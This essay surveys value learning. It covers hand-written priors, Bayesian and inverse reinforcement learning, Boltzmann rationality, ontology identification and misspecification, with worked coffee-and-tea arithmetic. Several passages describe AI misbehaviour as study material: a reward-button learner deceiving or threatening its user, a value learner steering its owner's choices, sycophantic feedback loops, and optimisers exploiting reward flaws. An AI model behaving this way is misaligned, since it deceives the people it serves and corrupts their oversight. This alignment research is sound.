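# Hand-written priors over human values and the case for inverse reinforcement learning

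## What is a prior over human values, and what does it mean for a method to scale?

A prior over human values is a set of starting probabilities that a machine gives to different accounts of what a person wants, before it has any evidence about that person. In AI alignment, the field that studies how to get artificial systems to do what people want, designers usually express a goal as a reward function, a rule that assigns every state or outcome a number for how good it is. A chess program's rule can simply be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. It is hard to write one for a household robot because nobody has a full list of what matters in a house, or knows how to weigh a clean floor against a quiet evening. A prior lets designers express this uncertainty. They give the machine many candidate reward functions, state how likely each one is, and have it revise those probabilities as it watches people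 act.

Someone still has to come up with the candidates and the starting probabilities. Many researchers doubt that people can do this by hand in enough detail for machines far more capable than their designers. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the best-known way to learn some of this from data instead. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well on it, whereas an IRL program receives examples of behaviour and infers the reward function behind them.

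### Three ways to give a machine its goal

The simplest way to specify human values is to write one reward function and have a machine maximise it. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, argues in *What is ambitious value learning?* that trying to write a good specification by thinking hard is unlikely to work, since even small errors can lead to bad results.

Designers can instead write a prior over many reward functions and update it with evidence. Ramachandran and Amir gave this approach its standard form in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). They assumed the learner already had a prior, and they treated each of an expert's actions as evidence about the expert's reward function. They used a probability distribution because behaviour seldom identifies a single reward function, and a distribution can represent several candidates at once. In their opening example, an agent moves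 among four states and keeps returning to one of them. At least three kinds of reward function, each with its high value in a different place, could explain this behaviour.

The third option is to learn as much of the prior as possible too. In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018) collected demonstrations from many related tasks and trained a neural network on them, so that a few small adjustments to its parameters, based on a handful of demonstrations, would produce a good reward function for a new task. The parameters before adjustment serve as the prior. They point out that earlier IRL systems mostly relied on features that engineers had picked by hand, and that picking the features already amounts to a strong prior about what could matter. Their method doesn't use hand-picked features, but it still uses a fixed formula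 for how demonstrators act on their rewards and assumes that the new task comes from the same family as the old ones.

Designers can also get a prior from a language model. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) gave simulated robots a reward function written by a language model, and the robots learned a correction to it. On one suite of tasks, this was the best of three starting points. On a locomotion task from another suite, the language model's function rewarded the robot for not moving forward, so the correction first had to cancel that reward.

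### Bayes' rule for values

The arithmetic behind a prior is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. For values it reads:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

Here R is one candidate reward function. P(R) is its probability before any evidence, and P(behaviour | R) is the probability that a person whose values are R would have acted as this person did. Their product, rescaled so that all candidates' results add up to 1, is the probability of R after the evidence. A candidate's probability rises when the observed behaviour is more likely under it than under the other candidates.

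Someone has to supply three parts before the rule can run: the hypothesis space, which is the set of reward functions the learner can consider; the prior weights, which are the numbers P(R); and the behaviour model, which is the assumed link from what a person values to what they do, mistakes included. The behaviour model turns each reward function into a policy, a rule that specifies an agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. A prior is hand-written in the full sense when designers specify all three parts themselves.

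Besides ranking individual guesses, the prior weights encode which values tend to go together. Ramachandran and Amir built such a prior for adventure games in which a player explores a dungeon for treasure. They reasoned that similar situations probably have similar rewards, and wrote that correlation into P(R). For example, once the player has the chest, it no longer matters whether the door is locked. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) applies a similar idea to people. Some human values are means to others, so a learner could infer some of a person's values from their other values as well as from their behaviour.

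Stuart Armstrong argues in *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* that a prior over preferences is of little use by itself. No observation bears on preferences until somebody assumes a "bridging law" connecting the two, and he thinks almost all of the difficulty lies in that assumption rather than in choosing P(R). In his view, designers need a single joint distribution over reward functions and policies. In the notation above, this is the product P(behaviour | R) × P(R), with neither factor fixed in isolation. The assumptions built into the usual behaviour model make his argument persuasive.

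### Boltzmann rationality

The usual model is Boltzmann rationality, in which a person chooses better options exponentially more often than worse ones. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, set it out in a form that covers many kinds of behaviour, from demonstrating a task to pushing a robot away or switching it off. In the simplest case, where each option has a definite reward:

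P(choosing a) = exp(β × R(a)) / Σ exp(β × R(b)), with the sum running over every available option b

The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best option. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the most common version of the formula leaves β out, which amounts to setting it to 1. The same survey reports that β can't be estimated from choices without some known reward to calibrate against. This is because the formula uses only the product of β and the rewards, so choices can't distinguish someone who likes coffee twice as much from someone who chooses twice as reliably. Standard methods therefore treat β as a fixed number, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026). That paper proposes varying β with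 how trustworthy each piece of feedback is likely to be.

One argument for using an exponential, rather than another curve that rises with reward, goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959, and Pitis (2026) retraces it in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*. Suppose the odds of choosing a over b depend only on the difference d between their values, regardless of the other options, and write those odds as ψ(d). With three options, the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c must equal the odds of a over c, so ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂), where d₁ is the difference between a and b and d₂ is the difference between b and c. The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd) with β above zero, and the Boltzmann formula follows. Jeon and colleagues derive the same formula differently. They assume only that a person gets, on average, within some margin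 of the best available reward, and find that the most spread-out pattern of choices consistent with this is the Boltzmann one. A wider margin means a lower β.

These derivations make the model a principled default, but they don't establish that people choose this way. Luce wanted to describe human choice, whereas Pitis offers his derivation as a standard for designing artificial agents.

### Coffee and tea

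For example, a person chooses between coffee and tea ten times and picks coffee seven times. The designers allow two reward functions, one that values coffee at 1 and tea at 0, and one that swaps those values. They assume the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1.

If the person prefers coffee, the formula gives a probability of e/(e + 1), about 73%, for coffee on each occasion and 27% for tea. If the person prefers tea, these probabilities are reversed. Each cup of coffee therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the coffee hypothesis by e (about 2.72), and each cup of tea divides them by e. Seven cups of coffee and three of tea multiply the odds by e⁴, or about 55.

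The machine's conclusion depends on its prior. If it starts with even odds, it ends with a 98% probability that the person prefers coffee. If its designers thought coffee drinkers were rare and set the prior odds at 1 to 99, the same ten cups would raise the probability to only about 36%, so tea would still be more likely.

More evidence can correct bad weights of this kind. With ten further choices in the same proportion, the factor becomes e⁸, nearly 3,000, and the machine that started at 1 to 99 reaches about 97%. But evidence can't correct a weight of exactly zero, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. Leaving a reward function out of the hypothesis space has the same effect. If we add a third candidate, on which both drinks are equally good, to the example with ten cups and even weights, the probability of the coffee candidate falls from 98% to 68%, and the new candidate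 gets 31%. The person's choices are the same, but the designers had not allowed for indifference, so the machine had treated a mild lean as a firm preference.

The behaviour model matters as much. With β = 0.1, which describes someone who chooses nearly at random, the ten cups give odds of only about 1.5 to 1, and the even-handed machine ends at 60%. The formula itself can also mislead, because, as Pitis warns, its central assumption fails when options are similar to one another. If a second, identical pot of coffee is treated as a separate option, the formula predicts that a coffee-lover's chance of taking tea falls from 27% to 16%, although few people would drink less tea because of the extra pot.

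### From belief to action: Dewey's value learner

A machine that holds probabilities over reward functions still needs a rule for acting on them. Daniel Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed one. His worry was that an agent built on reinforcement learning maximises its rewards, which is a different goal from any that people have, so a very capable one would often work against them. His alternative, the value learner, has no single goal at the outset. It has a pool of possible utility functions (a utility function here plays the part of a reward function, and scores a whole history of events) and a rule that assigns each a probability given what has happened so far. The value of a history h is then an average over the pool:

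value of h = Σ P(U | h) × U(h), with the sum running over every utility function U in the pool

The agent takes the actions it expects to lead to histories with a high average. In the coffee case, a value learner that ended at 36% would score a cup of coffee at 0.36 and a cup of tea at 0.64. It would serve tea to somebody who had picked coffee seven times out of ten, and that would be the correct action according to its own scores.

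LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this literature appeared, compares the design to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. The comparison is apt because Dewey's proposal defines what a machine should do with a prior but leaves open where the prior comes from. Designers provide both the pool and, in his words, "an idea of what constitutes evidence" about the utility function, which is again Armstrong's bridging law.

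*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) identifies a further gap. Learning values differs from learning facts because the agent already has values while it learns, and these can give it a reason to interfere with the learning. If tea is easier for a machine to make, for example, the machine might gain by persuading its owner to choose tea and then counting those choices as evidence of what the owner values. Armstrong claims a full solution for agents that hold probability distributions over utility functions, but allows that this design may be too restrictive.

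### What it means to scale

Hand-written assumptions might work well enough for a coffee machine. Whether they would work for a much more capable system is a question of scalability. The usual definition of scalability comes from Paul Christiano, on Arbital's *Scalable AI control* page. He uses "AI control" to mean narrowing the gap between how well AI systems can serve our values and how well they can pursue other values. A control method is scalable if it keeps working, and preferably works better, as AI systems become more capable, without needing a continuing supply of new ideas.

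Christiano says a method scales with respect to a particular kind of progress, such as faster computers or better optimisation, since capability can improve in different ways. He would accept a technique that made each future system 1% harder to deploy, but not one that depends on insights nobody has had yet. For systems that learn from feedback, he suggests imagining a learner that always picks the output with the highest reward and asking whether the method would still work.

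His first example of a method that does not scale is a reward button. A user asks a reinforcement learner to do things and presses the button when the learner succeeds. This is reasonable for a weak learner. As the learner improves, it comes to know more than the user about, say, planning parties, and the user ends up rewarding plans that look good over plans that are good. The learner's objective is also the reward signal itself, so a sufficiently capable learner has reason to deceive or threaten the user to get it.

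The other example is a car that learns by copying a human driver. If the copying works, the car also reproduces the driver's delay of a few hundred milliseconds before responding to brake lights. Improving the learning algorithm won't remove this delay, because it is part of what the algorithm copies. Systems that pursue the goals of driving directly will surpass this car.

As AI progresses, the button becomes dangerous and the imitator falls behind. Falling behind also counts as a failure of control. Christiano (2017), in slides also titled *Scalable AI control*, argues that the aligned version of a system should be nearly as efficient as the original, and should stay so as the ingredients improve, because otherwise developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment.

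On the Arbital page, Christiano guesses that people will be good at building systems that do what they want by the time they are good at building systems that do anything. He expects some progress in designing rewards but sets it aside to see the problem clearly, so his test is not a forecast. A method that fails it needs further ideas, which may well arrive.

LessWrong's entry on value learning claims that the method improves as capabilities increase, which would make it unusual among alignment techniques. This is plausible for part of the method, since a stronger learner can compare more candidates and take in more behaviour, but the parts that designers fixed by hand don't improve. A computer a million times faster, given the same ten cups and the same prior odds of 1 to 99, still arrives at 36%. More cups would correct those odds, but they would not add indifference to a hypothesis space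 that lacks it.

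## What would a designer have to write down?

The designers of the coffee machine had to write down two reward functions, a pair of prior odds and a value for β. Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, tried to work out the equivalent list for a machine that learns what a person values in general and then acts on it by itself. She conceded that building such a machine might be a bad idea and that her models were almost certainly wrong. They were the most concrete account of value learning she could give at the time, and they show how long the list gets.

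### A world in twenty lines

Her list starts with an ontology, the set of concepts in which an agent describes the world. Values depend on one, because a person can only value a clean floor if their picture of the world contains floors. In Taylor's formal version an ontology has four parts:

- a type of state, which fixes what a complete description of the world at one moment contains;
- a probability distribution over starting states;
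- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action;
- an observation function, which gives the probability of what the agent will see in each state.

Her example is a vacuum cleaner in a row of ten squares. A state consists of the cleaner's position and which squares are clean. The cleaner starts on a random square, and each square has a 50% chance of starting clean. It can move left, move right or suck, and sucking cleans its current square nine times out of ten. It can only see whether that square is clean. This world has 10,240 states (ten positions times 2¹⁰ patterns of dirt), but the program that defines it is only about twenty lines long.

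The next item is a utility function. Taylor's function counts the clean squares at each moment, gives each moment 1% less weight than the one before, and adds up the results. A floor that stays spotless forever scores 1,000, and a floor with one permanently dirty square scores 900. The function is short enough for a designer to see what it leaves out. For instance, it ignores noise, so a machine could clean all night without lowering its score.

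A value learner doesn't have this function. It has a record of somebody operating the cleaner: they suck, see a clean square, move right, see another clean square, move right, see a dirty one, and suck again. To infer the person's values from this record, the learner needs a behaviour model that covers every combination of ontology and utility function. Economists commonly assume that people maximise expected utility. Taylor finds this psychologically unrealistic and asks for a model in which people sometimes choose badly, but her program, which has code for the world and the values, doesn't include one. She also sets aside the problem of distinguishing the person from their surroundings, which a real machine would have to solve first.

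### Whose concepts?

The vacuum cleaner's world has a single ontology, but a person and a machine may describe the same world in different concepts. Taylor considers two designs for this case. In the first, the machine treats the person's ontology as unknown and has a joint prior over ontologies and utility functions. In the second, it assumes that the person's values are about the world as the machine describes it, so only the utility function and the behaviour model remain uncertain. Designers have much less to specify in the second design, and Taylor notes that existing IRL methods work this way because they do not distinguish between the two ontologies.

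She rejects it because people act on their own picture of the world. Young children often think that a tall, narrow glass holds more juice than a short, wide one when the amounts are equal. Suppose a thirsty child reaches for the tall glass. A machine that describes the scene in terms of volume can infer that the child likes tall glasses, which is wrong, or it can treat the choice as a mistake. But to predict this mistake, and similar ones with jugs and bottles, the behaviour model has to describe how the child thinks about quantity, so the designers still have to write down the child's ontology in that model. Taylor's own example is a person who miscalculates because they don't know the quantum physics in the machine's model, and the machine has the same two options.

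*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* later made the point formally for IRL, showing that a learner that ignores a person's concepts can get their values systematically wrong, and that inferring concepts and values together reduces the problem. In its experiments, participants also reasoned about other people's concepts when working out what those people valued.

Taylor's first design avoids the mistake with the glasses but needs a much larger prior. She expects that, without a good theory of cognitive science, this prior would give the true human ontology and utility function a very low probability or zero. If the probability is zero, no evidence can raise it.

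A machine that got the person's values right could choose plans that go well according to the person's own picture of the world, but it would then lose the benefit of any knowledge the person lacked. In that picture, a plan that relied on unfamiliar nanotechnology would do nothing. To use its own knowledge, the machine has to translate the person's values into its own ontology. Taylor expects this to be especially hard for a concept like autonomy, which matters to people but may not correspond to anything that helps a machine make predictions. She concludes that none of her models would do anything useful with superhuman intelligence, and that the most powerful ones would require "essentially solving cognitive science".

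### Diamonds without atoms

Translation is hard even for goals much simpler than autonomy. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Nate Soares (2015) imagines programmers who want a machine to make diamond. They think of matter as atoms, so they label each training outcome with the number of carbon atoms in it that are bound to four other carbon atoms. They also hard-code a tool that finds the atoms in the machine's model of the world. Then the machine learns nuclear physics. Its new model is built from protons, neutrons and electrons instead of atoms, so the tool may find no carbon anywhere. In that case, every outcome contains zero diamond under the new model, and no action is better than any other. The machine's choices then depend on the tiny probability it still gives to a world where fundamental carbon atoms exist somewhere.

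A chemist would see immediately that a nucleus with six protons belongs to a carbon atom. Ontology identification is the problem of getting a machine to make this kind of connection reliably, for whatever model of the world it learns next. Soares thinks the machine might return to its original training data each time its model improves and work out again what the labels referred to. He calls this promising but says formalising it would need new ideas.

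The problem goes back to Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which also explains why it matters for values written by hand. Programmers can only assign values to states in an ontology they understand. They usually understand an ontology they designed, but may not understand one that a machine has learned from experience. De Blanc therefore proposed writing the values once, in a simple ontology, and using a procedure to translate them into others. The procedure searches for a mapping between two models that lets each simulate the other as accurately as possible.

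He tried it on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a four-square corridor. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best mapping from ten runs matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one and split the new middle square about evenly between the two old middle squares. The right-hand end kept all of its value, as most people would want.

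De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it wouldn't be practical for large ontologies. The method represents each action as a table with a row and a column for every state. Taylor's vacuum cleaner example, with ten squares and three actions, would need three tables of about 105 million entries each.

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* considers the possibility that a faithful translation of human concepts would be too long to fit inside the system. In that case, full value alignment would be impossible, and so would reliably following instructions, because the system couldn't represent what the words mean. Even if it cared about keeping humans around, its concept of a human might not include us.

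### What examples leave open

Designers could try to avoid all this by giving examples of good and bad outcomes instead of a definition. Soares compares this to recognising cats in video, where writing a rule by hand is close to hopeless but people can train a system to do it.

A set of examples usually fits more than one rule. Soares retells a well-known parable in which researchers train a program to spot tanks hidden among trees. They photograph empty woods on one day and woods with tanks on the next. The program does very well, even on photographs held back for testing, but then does badly on new photographs. The first day was sunny and the second was cloudy, and the program had learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. With values, the training set might contain happy people, labelled good, and people suffering pointlessly, labelled bad. The simplest rule that fits may be that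 human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are good, in which case cheap animatronic dolls would score well. A designer could easily forget to include a doll labelled as worthless.

People can also leave out something that they don't know is relevant. Soares cites a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to develop an oscillating circuit. The algorithm ran on real hardware, and the circuit it produced used the board's printed tracks as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. If it had run on an abstract model of the board with every feature that people had thought relevant, it would have produced an ordinary oscillator, because the model would not have included radio.

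Soares wants a machine to notice which features its examples don't cover and to ask about them. But any set of examples covers only a small part of what might matter. He imagines a machine that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation, and that doesn't ask whether happy people need brains until long after the programmers have lost interest. People find it obvious that brains matter more than wind patterns. A machine needs some of this knowledge before it can ask sensible questions, so it needs a prior over what people might care about.

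Soares suggests that a machine with a detailed model of its operators might already have the knowledge it needs. But designers would then have to define explicit rules for extracting a person's preferences from a model of that person. Those rules are a behaviour model, which Taylor did not specify.

### Donuts and temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a behaviour model by hand, and their work is the best argument for doing so. They object to treating human error as random noise around the best choice, as the Boltzmann model does. Someone who smokes every day and wishes they could quit is making the same mistake repeatedly, so a learner that assumes errors are random will infer that this person wants to smoke.

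"Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents" models agents that can go wrong in two systematic ways. An agent may have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop is open. It may also discount the future hyperbolically, which means dividing the value of an outcome by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets how impatient the agent is. If k is 1 and the delay is in days, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 now, so the agent prefers $100 today. But it prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the first is worth about $3.44 now and the second about $3.23. When day 30 arrives, the agent changes its mind and takes the $100. A sophisticated agent expects this change and plans around it, while a naive agent doesn't expect it.

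The task is set on a small grid of streets with two donut shops, a vegetarian cafe and a noodle shop. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to the cafe but goes into a donut shop she passes on the way. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop.

To infer what an agent like Alice values, the learner considers combinations of five things: her utility for each place, her beliefs, her type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting), her impatience k, and a noise level that has the same role as β. Evans and colleagues gave each of these a uniform prior within fixed limits. The prior weights therefore carry little information, and nearly all of the hand-written knowledge is in the choice of these five things. A simplified agent without false beliefs takes about twenty lines of code, as Taylor's ontology did.

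In one test, the agent goes to a donut shop on two trips and takes the long way to a cafe on a third. A learner that doesn't model time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and has to explain the cafe visit as noise. The full model, which does model it, gives a 59% probability that the agent prefers the cafe. When Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, 54% judged that the agent preferred the cafe.

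The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 59% is one learner's degree of confidence and the 54% is a share of people. With the reported margin of 7 points, the true split among people could easily be even. That would still be evidence against the idea that people infer preferences by counting visits, since nearly all of them would then have said donuts.

The other two experiments give better evidence that people explain behaviour in this way. In one, 120 people learned that the agent had accurate knowledge and saw earlier trips that suggested it liked the cafe. They rated several explanations of Alice's route or Beth's, and gave the highest ratings to yielding to temptation and avoiding it. In the other, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations, such as that Alice didn't know about the nearer donut shop or preferred the further one, or that Beth was heading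 for the noodle shop and found it closed. For both routes, their three leading explanations matched the model's, and temptation ranked below false beliefs and ordinary preferences. One walk across a small grid can therefore have several good explanations, even when the designers have allowed for only two kinds of error.

Evans and colleagues called their paper a first step and named more realistic settings as a priority. They also wanted a better standard than human judgement. A model that agrees with people will repeat any mistakes they make about each other's values. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funded the project, lists among its aims the theoretical question of whether the approach could let an AI learn all human values.

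Researchers have kept adding human imperfections to such models. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a person who is still learning how to get what they want. One of their models assumes that the person has no regret in the technical sense, meaning that over time their average result becomes about as good as the best fixed strategy's. The other assumes that the person gradually approaches an optimal Boltzmann policy. They prove guarantees for some ways of learning such a person's preferences and show that in other cases none is possible. Framing effects, where people choose differently depending on how the options are described, would need yet another model. Evans and colleagues mention these effects but leave them out.

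### A few hundred lines

Nobody knows how long the complete list would be. Two commenters debated this under a 2015 post by Kaj Sotala on whether machines would naturally learn concepts like ours. Jacob Cannell, the more optimistic of the two, thought that a designer with unlimited computing power and a perfect record of what people would do in every situation could specify a suitable learner in "a few hundred lines of code". The code would describe a human as some kind of reinforcement learner with a utility function, and inference would fill in the rest. He argued that with so much data, the prior would hardly matter.

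Christiano agreed that this learner would predict people very well, but he doubted that it would find their values. He said he would be very surprised if the brain had a separate part that implements a utility function. Designers can include a box labelled "utility function" in their model, but in the version that best fits the data, that box may contain something else. He gave the example of a reward of 1 whenever the person does what a detailed model of their brain predicts. That reward can fit the data arbitrarily well, whereas any model that assumes the person pursues goals perfectly will fit badly, because people make mistakes. A machine that maximised that reward would at best reproduce the person's behaviour, including the smoking.

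Christiano also did not think that designers could describe a person as rational and treat every departure from rationality as noise. People make some mistakes because they don't have time to think of everything relevant. To predict what they will overlook, the noise model has to specify how people think, and he suspected that it would end up exactly as complex as the brain.

Cannell then wrote out the equations for a simple version and found part of the problem himself. The reward function and the model of the world could substitute for each other, so the learner could set every reward to 1 and explain the person's behavior entirely through the world model. He started adding structure to prevent this. He would limit the world model to roughly the complexity of the human cortex, and train it first on situations in which nobody acts, so that it couldn't absorb the person's values. Later in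 the exchange he wrote that the IRL approach, taken all the way, seems to require reverse engineering the brain, though he remained fairly optimistic that people would manage this for the parts that learn values.

Christiano had the stronger argument about how much code designers would have to write, though neither he nor Cannell ran an experiment. Unlimited data can be enough to predict what a person will do, but the designers' code still has to specify which part of the explanation counts as the person's values, and Cannell's version of that code kept growing.

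That job would be easier with a good definition of values. Sotala argues in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that no satisfactory definition exists and that the standard concept of preference isn't sufficient. He proposes that values are mental representations that encode the brain's value function, which in reinforcement learning is an estimate of how much reward a situation will lead to. If he is right, the box in Cannell's model would refer to something in the brain, but the designers would still need to know how to find it.

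### Deriving some values from others

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* offers a way to shorten the list. It rejects the common assumption that human values are irreducibly complex. Its author has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. This belief follows from things that almost everyone values, such as health, and from what scorpions do, so it doesn't depend on having observed the cousin near scorpions.

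The paper turns this into a formula for V(o), the total value that a person gives to an outcome o:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x), with the sum running over every outcome x that o affects

Here r(o) is the value of o for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is how much o changes the expected value from x, according to the person's own beliefs. The paper's example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. Suppose she values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. Her expected loss from flu falls from 20 to 5, so being vaccinated is worth 15 to her, even if she doesn't value it for its own sake. If she believed she was already immune, it would be worth nothing.

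An IRL system that observed Miriam's choice might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. It would then have no reason to expect her to wash her hands in flu season. A learner that used the formula could infer that she wants to avoid flu and therefore predict the hand-washing. It could also handle outcomes with no past choices to learn from, such as a new kind of catastrophe. The paper cites work in neuroscience that explains much of human motivation as expected-value calculations in a common currency. This gives some support to Cannell's picture of the brain, although a common currency doesn't require a separate module.

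If the argument is correct, designers need to write down only the values that people hold for their own sake and a model of what each person believes leads to what, not a separate entry for every outcome a person might care about. They wouldn't have to list a flu vaccine, for example, because it is a means to an end. The paper doesn't test this idea with an experiment, and both parts are still large. The beliefs are Taylor's unknown human ontology in another form. The basic values could include fast cars, burgers, freedom of speech and Liverpool scoring, which the paper mentions as things people value that don't obviously reduce to anything simpler.

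The paper also leaves open what to do when a value rests on a mistake. Unlike Evans's smoker, who wants to quit and fails, the smoker in this paper is content to smoke, but only because they wrongly believe that it barely affects their health. A learner could infer the belief and the habit correctly and still not know whether to help this person smoke. More observations of the smoker won't settle that, so the designers would have to decide.

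## Why is a hand-written prior expected to fail with powerful learners?

Suppose a team writes a prior by hand, with candidate values, starting weights and a model of how people err. Even if it works in a coffee machine, there are four main reasons to expect trouble when the team puts it into a system that can plan for a whole household or company. The prior may omit the truth, strong optimisation tends to exploit the prior's mistakes, learning has outperformed hand-coded knowledge in other parts of AI, and someone has to keep the prior up to date. These reasons come from separate literatures, and some are much stronger than others.

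### When the truth is missing

Twenty choices were enough to correct the coffee machine's bad prior odds because the true answer was among its candidates. Misspecification means that the learner's assumptions exclude the true answer.

Suppose a person prefers tea on reflection but usually drinks coffee from habit, choosing coffee 70 times out of 100. The designers have allowed two candidates, one who prefers coffee and one who prefers tea, and have assumed β = 1 for both. With 40 more coffees than teas, the machine ends with odds of e⁴⁰ to 1, or more than 200 quadrillion to 1, that the person prefers coffee. Its arithmetic is correct and one of the candidates has the right values, but the designers have assumed that a person with those values would mostly drink tea.

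A quantity called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence explains where such a learner ends up. It measures how badly a candidate's predictions fit what really happens:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x)), with the sum running over every possible observation x

P(x) is the true frequency of x, and Q(x) is the probability the candidate assigns to x. The divergence is zero if the two always match. In the example, the true frequency of coffee is 70%. The coffee candidate predicts 73%, for a divergence of 0.002, and the tea candidate predicts 27%, for a divergence of 0.402. The difference of 0.4 is the average amount each choice adds to the logarithm of the odds in favor of the coffee candidate, so 100 choices add about 40.

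In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) showed that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian learner with a wrong model ends up with all its belief in a limited set of candidates. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes these as the candidates with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Berk also showed that belief need not settle within the set. If the person is really indifferent and takes each drink half the time, the two candidates are equally far from the truth, and the odds drift with the running tally. After 100 choices, a lead of ten cups for either drink is ordinary, and it makes the machine 22,000 to 1 confident in the leading drink. A later run of the other drink can reverse this.

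"Nearest" here means nearest in predicted behaviour. The coffee candidate has the habitual coffee drinker's values backwards but predicts their behaviour almost perfectly, so a designer who checked its predictions would see nothing wrong. Bayesian learning isn't even guaranteed to reach the nearest candidate. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) found cases in which it fails to.

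A machine that acts on its conclusions can also produce the evidence that supports them. Once it concludes that the person wants coffee, it might start brewing a pot before anyone asks, and the person will drink more coffee because it's there. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends Berk's result to this situation. The learner's belief concentrates on the candidates that best fit the data its own actions generate. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply the same theory to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. In their account, a model that can't tell approval from accuracy agrees, gets approval, and treats the approval as evidence that it was right. This shows how such a loop could sustain itself, but not how much real sycophancy it explains.

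A broader prior escapes the theorem only if the added candidates include the truth. Breadth alone isn't enough, because *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a version of the theorem for priors with infinitely many parameters. Adding candidates also has drawbacks.

One drawback of adding candidates is that the data may separate them slowly or not at all. Suppose the designers add a candidate who prefers tea but takes coffee 70% of the time from habit. This candidate is exactly right, yet 100 choices raise its odds against the old coffee candidate by a factor of only 1.27. If the designers also add a candidate who prefers coffee and has the same habit, the two new candidates make identical predictions, so their relative odds are permanently fixed by the starting weights, which data were supposed to correct.

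Computation is another problem. Evans and colleagues' donut-shop learner considered combinations of five parameters. With ten settings for each, there would be 100,000 combinations, and a model with ten parameters would have ten billion.

Another possible reply is to change how the machine learns. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) studies learners that update less on each observation than Bayes' rule requires. As their updates get smaller, their long-run beliefs approach the mixture of candidates closest to the truth, and some of them outperform a Bayesian learner. For the habitual coffee drinker, the best mixture is about 93% coffee candidate and 7% tea candidate. It gives coffee a 70% probability, which exactly matches how often the person chooses it, but the machine still serves coffee.

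The mathematics here is well established, but it is uncertain how much any particular omission matters. A coffee machine can still make the right drink when its prior leaves out many facts about a person. But the theorem gives no reason to expect this, because it concerns only the fit to behaviour. Nobody has yet shown how to write a prior over human concepts and values that avoids the problem Taylor foresaw.

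### Optimisers find the mistakes

Small errors in a reward function can be harmful even if they are as likely to be too high as too low. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that somebody who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is right on average, because the option they pick is probably one whose value was overestimated.

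For example, suppose several options are equally valuable and the errors in their estimates follow a normal distribution. If you choose the option with the highest estimate, you will overestimate its value by 0.85 standard deviations on average when there are three options, and by 1.54 when there are ten. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that also covers options of unequal value. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the option that is really best, and its true value is at most as high. Its error (estimate minus true value) is therefore at least as large as the best option's. The best option's error averages zero, so the chosen option's error averages zero or more.

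When all the options are equally good, a chooser who overestimates one of them loses nothing by picking it. The chooser does lose when some options look good because of their flaws. Suppose a household robot searches for plans, and one plan in a thousand has a flaw that the robot's reward function misses. Each flawed plan scores higher than any sound plan but would be disastrous. A robot that considers ten plans has about a 1% chance of finding a flawed one. A robot with the same reward function that considers 10,000 plans is almost certain to find one, and it will choose it.

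This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of it for goals that omit something the person cares about. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, wants more of each, and has to make trade-offs because resources are limited. The machine pursues a proxy, a stand-in for the person's real goal, that includes only some of these attributes.

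Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement because these are easier to measure. Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As it shifts resources towards the proxy, the total first rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. If it continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the total is 14.1, lower than at the start. The proxy score rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

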